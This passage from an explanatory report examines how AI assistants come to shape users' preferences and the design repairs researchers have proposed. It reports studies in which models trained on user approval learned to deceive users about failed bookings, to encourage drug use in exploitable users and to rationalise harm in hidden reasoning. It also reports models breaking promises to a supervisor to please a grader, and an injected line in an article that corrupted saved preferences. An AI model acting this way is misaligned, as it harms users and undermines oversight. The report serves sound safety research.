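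The designer can find the problem from the diagram alone, without these numbers. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows a control incentive on a variable if and only if arrows lead from the decision through that variable to the utility. No choice of numbers can create the incentive without such a path, but the diagram doesn't show how strong the incentive is when a path exists. With the less burdensome and more accurate question from the dinner example, the path through Alice's preference is still there, but the assistant no longer gains by nudging her.

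Their example is a recommender that chooses posts to get clicks. The posts affect the user's opinions, which affect what she clicks. They suggest rewarding the recommender for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's preferences. The recommender still has a reason to choose posts the user would like, but changing her opinions no longer raises its reward. The model has to predict what the user would click before the posts change her opinions, so they propose training it to predict how many clicks each post would get if she saw it on its own.

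Retraining can bring the path back. Suppose developers score Alice's meals with a model of her choices from before she had the assistant, then refit the model every month to her latest choices. A nudge in March changes her choices, and those choices change the April model that scores her meals. The designer should therefore include the retraining schedule in the diagram. Never refitting the model avoids this path but has the drawbacks of initial reward.

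A control incentive is also narrower than the influence incentive defined earlier, because it leaves out side effects, such as the change in Derek's preferences under initial reward.

### Ignoring benefits that come through a protected variable

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, base a training method on the diagram. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate action. A person's political beliefs are an example. Their method removes the assistant's gain from changing those beliefs, without requiring the designer to say which beliefs are good.

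The procedure has four steps:

1. Separate the delicate variables, Z, from the rest of the state, S.
2. Choose a default action and estimate how Z would develop after it.
3. Score each possible action by letting it affect S as usual while Z follows its default course.
4. Choose the action with the highest score.

In the dinner example, Z is Alice's preference and the default is to leave it alone. Nudging without asking now scores 0.50 − 0.05 = 0.45. Asking and then nudging scores 0.90 − 0.15 = 0.75, and asking alone scores 0.80, so the assistant asks and doesn't nudge. Her answer is useful again because a nudge can no longer replace it, so the assistant has an incentive to learn her preference but not to change it.

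The designer can estimate the default course in three ways. The most principled is to simulate a policy the designer trusts. If that is too hard, the designer can use a rule for how preferences usually develop, or assume they stay as they are now. None of these estimates can depend on the action under evaluation, even indirectly, or the incentive returns.

Holding Z at its present value is crude, but the agent can still respond if Z changes for other reasons. Farquhar and colleagues show this with a robot trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns a reward of 1. The short way would earn 10, but a person is standing in it, and the robot can push that person into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and earns 10, while an agent that treats the person's position as fixed expects to gain nothing from the short way and takes the long one. If the person falls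 in for some other reason, the second agent takes the short way.

Similarly, if Alice's friends give her a taste for burgers, an assistant that updates Z before each decision will start sending them, while one that followed her initial preferences would keep sending salads. But the assistant that updates Z will also accept changes it caused by accident, because each decision starts from whatever Alice now wants.

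The main practical difficulty is estimating the effect that the method needs. Beyond a single time step, experiments can't identify it, because nobody can observe the same person both reacting to a recommendation and remaining unchanged by it. Designers therefore have to rely on a simulation or further assumptions. They also have to observe the delicate variables at least partly, which is hard when those variables are beliefs.

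Protecting a variable can also remove good reasons to affect it. Carey and Everitt discuss a related method that protects a user's instructions, which they say gives the agent no incentive to inform the user properly. If Alice's designer protects her beliefs as well as her tastes, the assistant gets no credit for the better choices she makes after it corrects a mistake about salt. If the correction takes any of her time, the assistant does best by saying nothing.

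### Influence without an incentive

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in a recommender simulation that Krueger and colleagues had built. The simulation has ten types of user and ten types of article. Users who click become more loyal and return more often, and all users become more interested in whatever they see. The team treated interests as delicate and loyalty as something a good service may fairly build. They ran the simulation 100 times for each method. All three ways of setting the default slowed the change in users' interests compared with ordinary training, and added less than 15 per cent to the training time. Accuracy was similar, and there was no clear effect on loyalty.

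The interests still changed. Even a recommender that chose at random changed them somewhat, because in this simulation seeing a topic always makes it more appealing. Accurate recommenders have a larger effect because they show the same topics repeatedly. Suppose a user likes sport. A random recommender shows him sport one time in ten, while one that has learned his taste might do so eight times in ten. The second recommender nudges him towards sport eight times as often, even though its objective doesn't reward changing his interests.

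So the method is safe only if the delicate variable is also stable, meaning that influence without a motive is unlikely to do harm. Stability is hard to prove, though a single bad example can disprove it. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political preferences may be fairly stable because they already withstand pressure from competing sides. That is less reassuring for an assistant that talks to Alice alone every day, since nobody may be pushing the other way. Farquhar and colleagues also consider a user who would be radicalised by the content he finds most interesting. The recommender still benefits from showing him that content, even though it no longer benefits from radicalising him.

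A designer could reward the system for keeping users' preferences as they are. Krueger and colleagues warn against confusing this with removing the incentive to change them, because such a reward would also discourage changes that come from good arguments or evidence.

### Charging the system for preference shifts

A penalty applies to the shift itself, so it covers side effects as well as deliberate influence. In their 2022 work on recommenders, Carroll and colleagues first modeled how users change. They trained a neural network on 7,500 simulated ten-step histories of what users saw and chose. The network estimates what a user will want next, and a designer can run it forward to estimate how a new recommender would change what users want before releasing it. To infer wants from choices, the method needs a known rule for how people choose, and they used a version of the Boltzmann-rational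 model.

The simulation represents preferences and articles as directions on a circle. Engagement is the cosine of the angle between a user's preference and an article, so it is 1 for a perfect match and −1 for an exact opposite. Users' preferences start at around 130 degrees. Users with preferences near 270 degrees choose most consistently, which lets a recommender earn more engagement from them. The simulation therefore builds in the prediction motive.

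They then defined two "safe" courses that a user's preferences might take. In one, the preferences stay as they were at the start. In the other, they develop as they would under a recommender that chooses at random, which stands in for having no recommender. The distance from each course is the engagement the chosen articles earn by the user's actual preferences, r, minus what the same articles would earn by the safe ones, r₀ or r_rnd. Subtracting a third of each distance from r gives

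r − ⅓(r − r₀) − ⅓(r − r_rnd) = ⅓(r + r₀ + r_rnd)

The penalised system therefore maximises the average of three scores, which matches the equal weights in their experiments. With full knowledge of how users change, the systems scored as follows:

| Recommender | By the preferences it induced | By initial preferences | By preferences under a random recommender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
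| Long horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Each figure is the total engagement over a sequence of recommendations, averaged over 1,000 sequences. The long-horizon system without a penalty scored highest when judged by the preferences it had created, but about zero when judged by the preferences people started with. The penalty raised the second score to 6.21 and cut engagement from 7.49 to 5.28. Carroll and colleagues call this 30 per cent loss slight, but a company that depends on engagement might not accept it.

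Some of the improvement follows from the set-up, because the penalised system was trained on the same three scores that the table reports. In a harder test, the systems were trained only on the learned model of users and then evaluated on the true simulated users. Judged by users' initial preferences, the penalised system scored 5.61 and the unpenalised one −1.24. The learned model ranked the two correctly but greatly overestimated the unpenalised system, putting the sum of its three scores at 7.17 when the true figure was 3.36. Its estimate for the penalised system was 15.15, close to the true 15.52. A designer can therefore trust the ranking more than the score, and shouldn't release a system just because its estimated score passes some threshold.

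The estimates would probably be worse with real data. About 40 per cent of the article selections in the training data were ones the random recommender would have shown, so the network had plenty of evidence about that baseline, but few companies show their users random content so often. The random recommender also changed people's preferences, which drifted towards 80 degrees.

The size of a penalty matters as much as its form. In the dinner example, let w be the weight on Alice's original preferences and 1 − w the weight on her later ones. The three policies score:

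| Policy | Score |
|---|---|
| Nudge without asking | 0.85 − 0.40w |
| Ask, then nudge | 0.83 − 0.08w |
| Ask only | 0.80 |

If w is below about 0.06, the assistant nudges her without asking. Between 0.06 and 0.375, it asks first and then nudges her towards her answer. It asks without nudging only if w is above 0.375. A moderate penalty therefore replaces crude influence with the subtler kind that passed both tests for steering, so an end to the crude nudging doesn't show that the penalty is large enough.

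### How far ahead the assistant looks

Changing a person often takes time, so a designer might hope to prevent it by giving the assistant a short optimization horizon. Carroll and colleagues' paper on changing reward functions identifies three effects of a short horizon. The assistant can't learn forms of influence that take more steps than the horizon contains. Other forms stop being worthwhile, as Bob's conversion does with a horizon of one or two steps. But the assistant also fails to account for any negative effects of influence that come after the horizon.

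Their example of a hidden harm is clickbait, which attracts a reader now but makes her trust the recommendations less afterwards. Suppose a trusting reader rates a good article 5 and clickbait 8. Clickbait leaves her disillusioned, so at the next step she rates a good article 1 and more clickbait 2. A good article restores her trust.

| Steps | Always good articles | Always clickbait |
|---|---|---|
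| 1 | 5 | 8 |
| 2 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 15 | 12 |
| 10 | 50 | 26 |

A recommender that looks only one step ahead chooses clickbait every time, because clickbait scores higher than a good article at that step (8 against 5 with a trusting reader, 2 against 1 otherwise). A recommender that looks two steps ahead and makes a new plan after each step never chooses it. With a trusting reader, the expected total is 5 + 8 = 13 if it starts with a good article and at most 8 + 2 = 10 if it starts with clickbait. Its plan is always to show a good article now and clickbait next, but it replaces that plan before the clickbait is shown. If the sequence had an end, the recommender would show clickbait at the final step, because losing the reader's trust would no longer lower any later score.

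Looking two steps ahead also protects Bob, because the recommender gains from converting him only if it looks at least three steps ahead. But if readers took one step longer to become disillusioned, the recommender would have to look three steps ahead to avoid clickbait, and it would then convert Bob. No horizon would prevent both clickbait and Bob's conversion. This conflict matters in practice because, according to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

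A short horizon may not reduce the prediction motive either, because the assistant in the dinner example gets its reward for the nudge the same evening. Putting the nudge and the meal in separate steps would remove that incentive, but it would also stop the assistant from asking questions, as myopic reward does.

Short horizons are also hard to enforce, as Krueger and colleagues found in 2020. In another test, they had agents play a prisoner's dilemma against their own previous move. Cooperating lowers an agent's reward now but raises it in the next round, so an agent that maximizes only its immediate reward should always defect. Q-learning and population-based training both sometimes produced agents that cooperated. A company that tries many versions of an assistant and keeps whichever has the most satisfied users after six months might reward planning ahead in the same way without noticing.

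Their proposed remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so another learner benefits from any change it makes. This worked in both tests but not in their recommender simulation. When Farquhar and colleagues tried it there, users' interests at first changed less than without swapping, because the recommender learned more slowly. Swapping then made the recommender more accurate, and by the end users' interests had changed more.

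### Limits on how far and how fast

A penalty lets an assistant influence Alice whenever the benefit is large enough. A hard limit doesn't. The "bounded influence" rule in *Constructive Alignment* measures the gap between the assistant's policy π and a baseline policy π₀ as

Δ(t) = d(E_π[θₜ], E_π₀[θₜ])

where d is a measure of distance. The total of Δ(t) over all steps may not exceed a budget B, and Δ(t) may not exceed δ_max at any step. The two limits are meant to cap the size and speed of change, but the formulas behave a little differently.

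Suppose θ is the weight Alice gives to health, from 0 to 1, and that without the assistant it would stay at 0.60. One honest conversation about her blood tests raises it permanently to 0.65. Δ is then 0.05 in every later month, and a budget of 0.6 runs out after a year, even though the assistant has done nothing since. The budget therefore limits how long a change lasts as well as how large it is. The second limit doesn't control speed. With δ_max at 0.10, an overnight jump of 0.09 is allowed, but a rise of 0.01 a month breaks the limit in the eleventh month. To limit speed, a designer should cap how much Δ can grow from one step to the next.

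An assistant that gains from influencing users will also use as much influence as the designer allows. In the dinner example, asking and then nudging changes what 8 per cent of users want. If the designer allows changes in only 4 per cent, the assistant's best policy is to nudge half of the users.

The choice of baseline can reverse the verdict. Suppose the weight Alice gives to health would fall from 0.60 to 0.40 in a year if she were on her own, and rise to 0.70 with a human dietitian. Let the cap on the gap be 0.10:

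| Weight on health after a year with the assistant | Gap from no help | Gap from a dietitian |
|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.25, over the cap | 0.05, within it |
| 0.40 | 0, within it | 0.30, over the cap |

If the baseline is no help, the rule forbids the assistant that supports Alice and allows the one that lets her diet get worse. The dietitian seems a better baseline, since Alice chose the product because she wanted to eat well. But that baseline builds a dietitian's idea of a good diet into the rule, and an equivalent for politics or religion would be much harder to defend. The designer also has to estimate the baseline, as with natural shifts reward.

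### Choosing between the repairs

| Repair | What the designer must know about the user | Helpful influence lost |
|---|---|---|
| Score by a model of the original user | What she wanted before the assistant affected her | Any help whose value depends on her preferences improving |
| Path-specific objective | Which parts of her to protect, and how they would develop by default | Teaching and persuasion that work through a protected part |
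| Penalty on shifts | How she chooses, how the system would change her, and which shifts are safe | Good changes outside the safe shifts, unless their benefit exceeds the penalty |
| Shorter horizon | How soon influence pays and how soon its costs appear | Help that pays off late, including many questions |
| Limits on influence | Her likely course under both the assistant and the baseline | Any change beyond the cap, even one she would welcome |

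Combining a path-specific objective with a limit is promising because the objective removes the assistant's reason to push Alice up to the limit, and the limit catches drift that the assistant has no reason to cause. If the assistant still reaches the limit, the designer should first suspect a side effect or a badly chosen default. Diana's fitness app would need an exception, since its purpose is to change her habits. The designer could let her choose the habit and the direction of change, and apply the limit to everything else.

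## Checking whether a deployed chatbot has this kind of uncertainty

Each repair so far changes an objective that a designer has written down. But most people who use an AI assistant today use a chatbot, which developers build by training a large language model (a neural network that predicts text). Nobody writes θ, or a belief about θ, into such a network. Before applying the earlier results to a chatbot, a designer has to check whether it contains anything that functions as a belief about θ.

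### One reward model for everyone

In the usual form of RLHF, people compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers fit a reward model to these choices. This is a second network that gives each answer a score r, and under the standard assumption a rater picks answer A over answer B with probability

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

which is the Boltzmann-rational model with two options. The developers then train the chatbot to produce answers with high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from how it wrote before.

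*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) considers a case in which 60 per cent of raters prefer direct answers and 40 per cent prefer answers with caveats. The best-fitting difference between the scores for the two kinds of answer is then ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. With a penalty of weight β for departing from the chatbot's starting behaviour, the best policy multiplies the starting probability of each answer by e^(r/β), where r is its score, and rescales. If the chatbot initially gives both kinds equally often and β is 0.1, it ends up giving every user direct answers 98 per cent of the time, although 40 per cent of raters preferred caveats.

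The reward model is a point estimate, a single best guess with no record of how uncertain it is. The same 0.41 would result if every rater slightly preferred directness and chose it 60 per cent of the time. An assistant with a belief over θ could treat the two cases differently. Suppose it starts with a 40 per cent probability that Alice wants caveats, and she responds to a direct answer by asking what could go wrong. If people who want caveats ask this three times as often as people who don't, the probability rises to 1.2/1.8, or 67 per cent, and the assistant should include caveats in its next answer.

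A chatbot trained with a fixed reward model may make the same adjustment. The reward model scores an answer together with the conversation before it, so training can reward answers that respond to hints like Alice's. But this training gives the chatbot little incentive to ask questions. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that raters usually compare conversations that differ only in the last message. A clarifying question therefore gets no credit for the better answer it makes possible one turn later.

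Scoring one message at a time also weakens the motive to nudge users toward predictable choices, because the objective doesn't count those later choices. Training on users' own ratings over longer periods can bring that motive back, along with other reasons to manipulate people.

### Many programs with the same behaviour

Even extensive training may not produce a belief over θ. Forum comments attributed to Rohin Shah, who debated rigging with Armstrong, give one reason. The commenter calls assistance games a great framework but argues that deep learning searches for a program that performs well on the training data. That program does the thinking, so it would itself have to stay uncertain about what people want and learn from what they do. Training constrains only how the program behaves on the training inputs. Many programs behave the same way on those inputs, and only some of them reason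 as an assistance game requires.

For example, one program might ask Alice about a burger because it assigns similar probabilities to two preferences she could have. Another might ask because it has learned that raters like questions when someone mentions a diet. If all the training conversations about food mention diets, the two programs will look identical in training. They will behave differently when Alice orders wine without mentioning her health, because only the first program's questions depend on uncertainty about what she wants.

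*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) tested a small case of this. In its task, an assistant recommends one of three flights in each of five rounds, and after each round it sees which flight the user wanted. The user's hidden θ is the weight she gives to departure time, duration, stops and price. The paper compared three versions of Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google: one with no extra training, one trained on the users' true choices, and one trained on the recommendations of a program that applies Bayes' rule exactly. The Bayes-trained version agreed with that program 84 per cent of the time and the version trained on true choices 69 per cent. The version with no extra training did little better than chance, which is one in three.

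Using a simple statistical read-out, the researchers could recover a belief about the user from the middle layers of both trained versions. But when they inserted a different belief, only the Bayes-trained version reliably changed its recommendation when it should have and kept it otherwise. It scored 0.77 on a measure that weighs both cases equally, while the version trained on true choices scored 0.52, which is close to chance. When the researchers fed the beliefs decoded from the version trained on true choices into an explicit calculation of expected value, agreement with the ideal program rose from 69 to 78 per cent. That network therefore contained useful information about the user that it didn't fully use in its recommendations.

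This supports the argument in the forum comments, since a developer who found the belief in that version could wrongly conclude that the model acted on it. It also answers part of the argument, because a different training signal did produce a model that used its belief to some extent. But the task was much easier than conversation, because θ had four known parts and never changed, and the model had an ideal program to copy.

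### Building the belief in

Laidlaw and colleagues handled this more directly in AssistanceZero, the Minecraft assistant described earlier. They gave the network a separate output that estimates the goal by assigning a probability to each type of block at every position in the building area. Other outputs propose the assistant's next action, estimate how well the game will go and predict what the human will do. During training, a search procedure uses these predictions to look several moves ahead, and the simulator supplies the true blueprint so that the estimate of the goal can improve.

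Such an assistant needs a realistic model of people. The researchers built one by recording five people over 18 building sessions and combining imitation of their moves with planning. With the resulting assistant, AssistanceZero, the simulated human needed 179 building actions instead of 245. An assistant trained to imitate an expert helper, as chatbots are in the stage before RLHF, reduced the number only to 241. Real participants rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, the imitator's at 1.7 and a human expert's at 4.0. The study did not compare AssistanceZero with a full RLHF assistant, partly because raters would struggle to judge a single move such as a step to the left.

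The forum comments also doubted that good methods existed for handling explicit probabilities over very large sets of goals. AssistanceZero is good evidence against that doubt, but weaker evidence against the point about learned programs. The assistant did just as well when the researchers switched off the search after training and let the action output decide alone. A learned policy was then making the decisions, and its success doesn't show how much it relied on the belief output.

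In one variant of the method, the researchers tried to reduce noise in training by rewarding the assistant only for its own building actions. They note that this no longer solves the assistance game and might teach the assistant to keep the human from building. Developers who adapt the method could introduce the same risk by making a similar change.

For chatbots, Laidlaw and colleagues offer only a plan. Messages would be the actions, and a written description of a task would be θ. One language model would play the user, and another would judge at the end whether the chatbot had completed the task. The chatbot would be rewarded for clarifying questions because the score would depend on the whole conversation. But the task description would stay fixed during the conversation, so this training would not teach a chatbot to avoid changing a user's preferences.

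### Asking questions from an explicit belief

Other researchers keep the belief outside the language model, where a designer can read it. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) learns from earlier users which preferences tend to go together. It then uses Bayes' rule to update its estimate of a new user's preferences after each answer, so an answer about one preference also shifts its estimates of the others. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) gives a language model several possible profiles of the user, each with a probability, and asks it for the question that would reveal the most. Another version gives each preference its own probability, which is simpler but treats a taste for low salt as unrelated to a taste for low fat.

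*HyperTrace* (2026) stores hypotheses about a user between sessions but assumes that her active preferences depend on what she needs in each session. The same person may want a direct answer to a coding question and a broader answer to an everyday one. A language model estimates how much she would like each answer under each hypothesis, and the system updates the hypotheses based on her choices.

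Developers can also train a chatbot to ask questions without giving it a separate belief about what the user wants. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) is closer to this approach. A good question is therefore weak evidence that a chatbot is weighing hypotheses about the user, since it may only have learned when people like to be asked.

### What a stored preference can remove

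Many chatbots save notes about their users. A note such as "prefers short answers" resembles a belief about θ, but it may have no probability attached and no limit on where it applies. *Remembered as Brief* (Cahyono, 2026) tested how such notes affect later answers. Its benchmark has 100 everyday decisions, each with two or three pieces of critical information that could change the decision or protect the user. Cahyono gave five models the same question and the same facts about the user, and changed only the saved notes on the user's preferences and character. An answer counted as incomplete only if two AI judges agreed that it left out a critical item.

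The effect of one saved line, "Prefers short, simple answers", was as follows:

| Model | Misses critical information, neutral memory | Misses it with the saved line | Makes a personal choice for the user with the saved line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 16% | 64% | 38% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 9% | 27% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 7% | 23% | 33% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 4% | 14% | 15% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4% | 12% | 3% |

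The last column covers 20 questions whose answer depends on the user's own priorities, such as which kind of life insurance to buy. With neutral memory, the models picked an option without explaining the trade-off at most 3 per cent of the time. When the saved line led a model to drop critical information, 78 to 96 per cent of the answers gave no sign that anything was missing.

A chatbot can also save a preference the user never stated. Cahyono had the models summarise a news article containing one line, addressed to AI assistants, about disliking long answers and warnings. Gemini and DeepSeek saved this as the user's preference every time. Later, 93 per cent of Gemini's answers and 84 per cent of DeepSeek's missed something critical. For example, when a user with an attached garage asked where to put a generator out of the rain, Gemini replied "Under an eave or awning" and left out the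 danger of carbon monoxide. Haiku never saved the line, and neither its answers nor Luna's got worse.

The models treated a preference about style as a decision about safety, and more uncertainty about the preference would not be enough to fix this. Suppose a one-sentence warning lowers an answer's value by 0.1 for someone who likes brevity, but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of preventing a loss of 1,000. Including it has an expected value of 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, even if the assistant is certain that the user likes short answers. The models also didn't need to omit the warning to be brief. When Gemini's memory held only the user's stated preference, it kept a warning about distance in a 23-word answer.

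Cahyono tried two remedies in a harder setting, where the memory described an anxious user who liked brevity and the user also asked for a simple answer. The first was an instruction never to leave out critical information and to mention any details the models omitted. It cut Gemini's silent omissions from 54 to 5 per cent, but the share of its answers that missed something fell only from 68 to 58 per cent. The second had the model list the essential points before it saw the user's profile, which restored more of the content in four of the five models. Cahyono put the memory notes directly into the models' prompts, so the figures don't measure the companies' own memory products, which may filter what they save or use.

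### Keeping up with a change of mind

A note can also go out of date. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) tracked 1,554 cases of a person engaging with a particular kind of content over time. The person kept coming back in 77 per cent of them, and the interest faded in 13 per cent. If engagement is a fair guide to what people want, a chatbot that never gave old notes less weight would be wrong in about one case in eight.

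Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Learning from Feedback for Personalized AI Assistants*, tested a quicker change in what the user wants. They trained two add-ons for a language model, one to teach by explaining and one to teach by asking questions. A separate program, the router, read the conversation and picked an add-on before each reply. At a random point in each lesson, a simulated student switched its preferred style without announcing it. The router could react only after the student's next message, but 76.7 per cent of the student's replies still contained no objection, compared with 79.2 per cent for a system that knew about the change in advance.

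So a system can follow a change of mind quickly without explicitly reasoning about θ. The router scores each style but uses the scores only to choose one, so it can produce the same tutor whether the top style leads by a little or a lot. It also doesn't ask the student when the scores are close. The students were language models following a script, and the tutor couldn't affect when their preferences changed or what they changed to.

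*Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) comes closer to the problem of influence. Its simulated users work with an agent in 99 sessions over four months, and in five of those sessions a user's preference changes because of something the agent did. For instance, a user might want more checks after an agent acted too freely. The benchmark gives every memory system the same scripted changes, which makes the comparison fair but means an agent can't cause more or fewer of them.

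### Learning what the grader wants

A chatbot could be uncertain about preferences and learn them well, but still serve the grader used in its training instead of its users. In reinforcement learning, the grader scores the model's outputs, and the model may learn to work out what the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards what users want, such a model behaves exactly like one that serves users.

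In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model does what it believes a grader rewards or what it believes its developer wants. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents. For one copy, the documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. For the other, they said that the grader rewards honesty, while the leadership wants the task finished. Each copy then did a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and could complete the task by breaking that promise.

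They did this at different stages of a training run of OpenAI's o3 model:

| Stage of training | Breaks the promise if the grader wants completion | Breaks it if the grader wants honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Similar experiments on harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, found a change in the same direction. On average across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users or leadership, while the balance between users and leadership changed comparatively little. The trend was weaker and less consistent on some tests.

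These figures show that a model can become more sensitive to a grader's wishes as training continues. They don't show how a released chatbot would treat Alice, because the run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. That sensitivity weakens the off-switch argument, because a model that aims at a grader's approval has a reason to protect Alice's honest answer only as far as the grader rewards it.

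### What developers say they want

An auditor should keep the rules developers publish for their models separate from evidence about what the models do. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (29 October 2026) says that models need to understand human intentions and values to use good judgement where instructions don't cover a situation. The Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave, treats instructions as usually the clearest signal of what people value. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the spec has a new part on how conversations and memories should inform a model's view of someone's preferences. Under the rules, models should also strengthen people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

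This resembles an assistance game in one way, because an instruction counts as evidence of what a person values. But the principle doesn't specify how strong that evidence is. Alice's request in January and her order in July are both instructions, so a model that follows the principle still has to decide which to give more weight.

Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, quotes OpenAI's statement that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new version of the spec similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, and objects that many of its new examples have obvious answers and give little guidance for hard cases.

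*Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, and the company uses it in training. It says that Claude should not influence people by exploiting psychological weaknesses or bypassing their reasoning, and that influence Claude would not be comfortable disclosing is a sign that something has gone wrong. It also says that people should return to Claude because it is useful to them, not because they feel compelled to. One test it gives for reliance on Claude is whether the person would endorse it on reflection. The disclosure rule would count against the false GPU label, but the reflection test would not help Bob, because he endorses his own conversion.

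### Questions for the developer

An auditor who wants to know whether the theory applies to a particular chatbot can ask its developer:

- Where does the system keep its estimate of what this user wants? If the answer is "in the network", has anyone changed that estimate and checked that the chatbot's advice changed with it?
- Did training score single replies or whole conversations? If a simulated user took part, could that user's preferences change, and could the chatbot change them?
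- What makes the chatbot ask a question, and does it ask less when the answer would matter less?
- Does each stored preference show its date, its source and the situations it covers? Can a web page or an email create one without the user's approval?
- Which warnings and options disappear from answers when the same user's memory is switched on?
- How many messages does it take to follow a change of mind, and does the developer record whether the chatbot helped to cause the change?
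- If the model came to believe that its grader rewarded something users dislike, whose side would it take? Has the developer tested the released version or only an earlier one?
- For each published rule about manipulation or wellbeing, which test measures compliance, and how often does the current model fail it?

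## Testing a chatbot for attempts to shape its users

Besides the developer's answers, an auditor needs evidence of how the chatbot affects people. Training may reward a chatbot for shaping its users, and the chatbot may be able to do so, but the users may not change. Incentive, ability and effect therefore need different experiments. The most direct evidence on incentive comes from training a language model on its users' approval.

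### Training on simulated approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that already had safety training. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, who gave a thumbs up to conversations they especially liked and a thumbs down to those they especially disliked. Training with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization then made the approved replies more likely and the others less likely. The rounds continued until the ratings stopped rising. Unlike the usual form of RLHF, this method doesn't need two answers to the same prompt, so it suits the ratings that companies collect from users for free.

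Other language models played the users. Conversations lasted one or two exchanges, in four settings:

| Setting | What the simulated users approved of | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Encouragement to give in to a temptation, such as drugs or violence | Encourage it and leave out the dangers |
| Booking | Hearing nothing about an error in a booking tool they couldn't see | Claim that the booking had worked, talk the user out of the trip, or carry on as if nothing had happened |
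| Advice | The experience of trying something harmful, such as smoking, after being unsure about it | Leave out the drawbacks, so that more users went ahead |
| Politics | Agreement with their opinions | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme with training. Models from Google's Gemma 2 family, with up to 27 billion parameters, developed it too.

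The four settings involve different kinds of influence. The false booking changes what a user believes. The therapy model tells people what they already want to hear, which can raise their ratings without changing their preferences. The advice setting comes closest to changing preferences, because users start out undecided and the model pushes them toward one choice. But the study measured ratings, actions and the model's replies, so it can't show whether anyone's preferences would have changed.

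### Singling out the exploitable users

Few people would approve of a therapist who encouraged them to take drugs, so Williams and colleagues ran the therapy setting again with only some users who rewarded harmful replies. These users' background descriptions hinted that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while the other descriptions suggested independence. Even when only 2 per cent of users were exploitable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them and treated nearly everyone else properly. When two users differed only in these traits, the model encouraged harmful behaviour in the exploitable one and gave the other sensible advice. The effect also appeared when the descriptions didn't say that anyone was gullible.

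A calculation with invented numbers shows why the model needs to tell users apart. Suppose 2 per cent of users are exploitable, and encouragement raises their ratings by 1 and lowers everyone else's by 1. Encouraging everyone changes the average rating by 0.02 − 0.98 = −0.96. Encouraging a single user raises the expected rating only if the model assigns a probability above 50 per cent to that user being exploitable. Moving from 2 per cent to above 50 per cent takes a clue that is more than 49 times as common among exploitable users as among the rest.

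Without such a clue, the model's uncertainty about its users would restrain it. Learning more about them makes it more dangerous because its objective is approval. In an assistance game, the assistant would learn from the same clue which users need more care.

The researchers didn't test that second kind of assistant. They gave the model no explicit belief over θ and never compared a model that was unsure what users wanted with one that knew. The results are strong evidence against using approval as an objective, but they don't show whether uncertainty about preferences would have reduced or increased the manipulation.

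### Repairs that moved the problem

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety training into every round. Even when safety examples made up as much as 75 per cent of the data, the harmful behaviour didn't fall by much. But the model scored better on standard safety benchmarks, which made it look safer than it was.

They then had another model, GPT-4o-mini, reject harmful conversations before the chatbot could learn from them. They tried a general question about harm, a written set of principles, a five-point scale and a version that used the rejected replies as bad examples. Filtering often helped, but no version worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, it stopped the chatbot from lying about the booking, but the chatbot learned instead to ask whether the user really wanted to travel in such bad weather, which is harder to spot than a false booking. In the therapy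 and politics settings, the filter removed most of the harmful conversations, but the chatbot still became harmful by learning from borderline ones that had passed.

Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed no difference between the manipulative models and the original. They showed none at all when only 2 per cent of the therapy users were exploitable. An auditor should therefore use conversations like those in the training data, and repeat each one with a different description of the user.

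Reading the model's reasoning was not a reliable test either. When it could reason in a hidden scratchpad, it nearly always justified the harmful reply as good for the user, sometimes by misreading what the user had said. An auditor who looked only for a stated plan to exploit someone would usually not find one.

The main limitation is that no real people took part, and the researchers chose feedback that a model could exploit. They concede that the advice setting is unrealistic but argue that only a small minority of real users need to give such feedback, which is reasonable given the 2 per cent result. However, the study can't show how often a commercial training run would produce the same behaviour. It also provides little evidence about slow changes like Bob's conversion. In exploratory runs with up to ten steps, training was too unstable to produce more harm than the short conversations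 did.

### A flattering update that users liked

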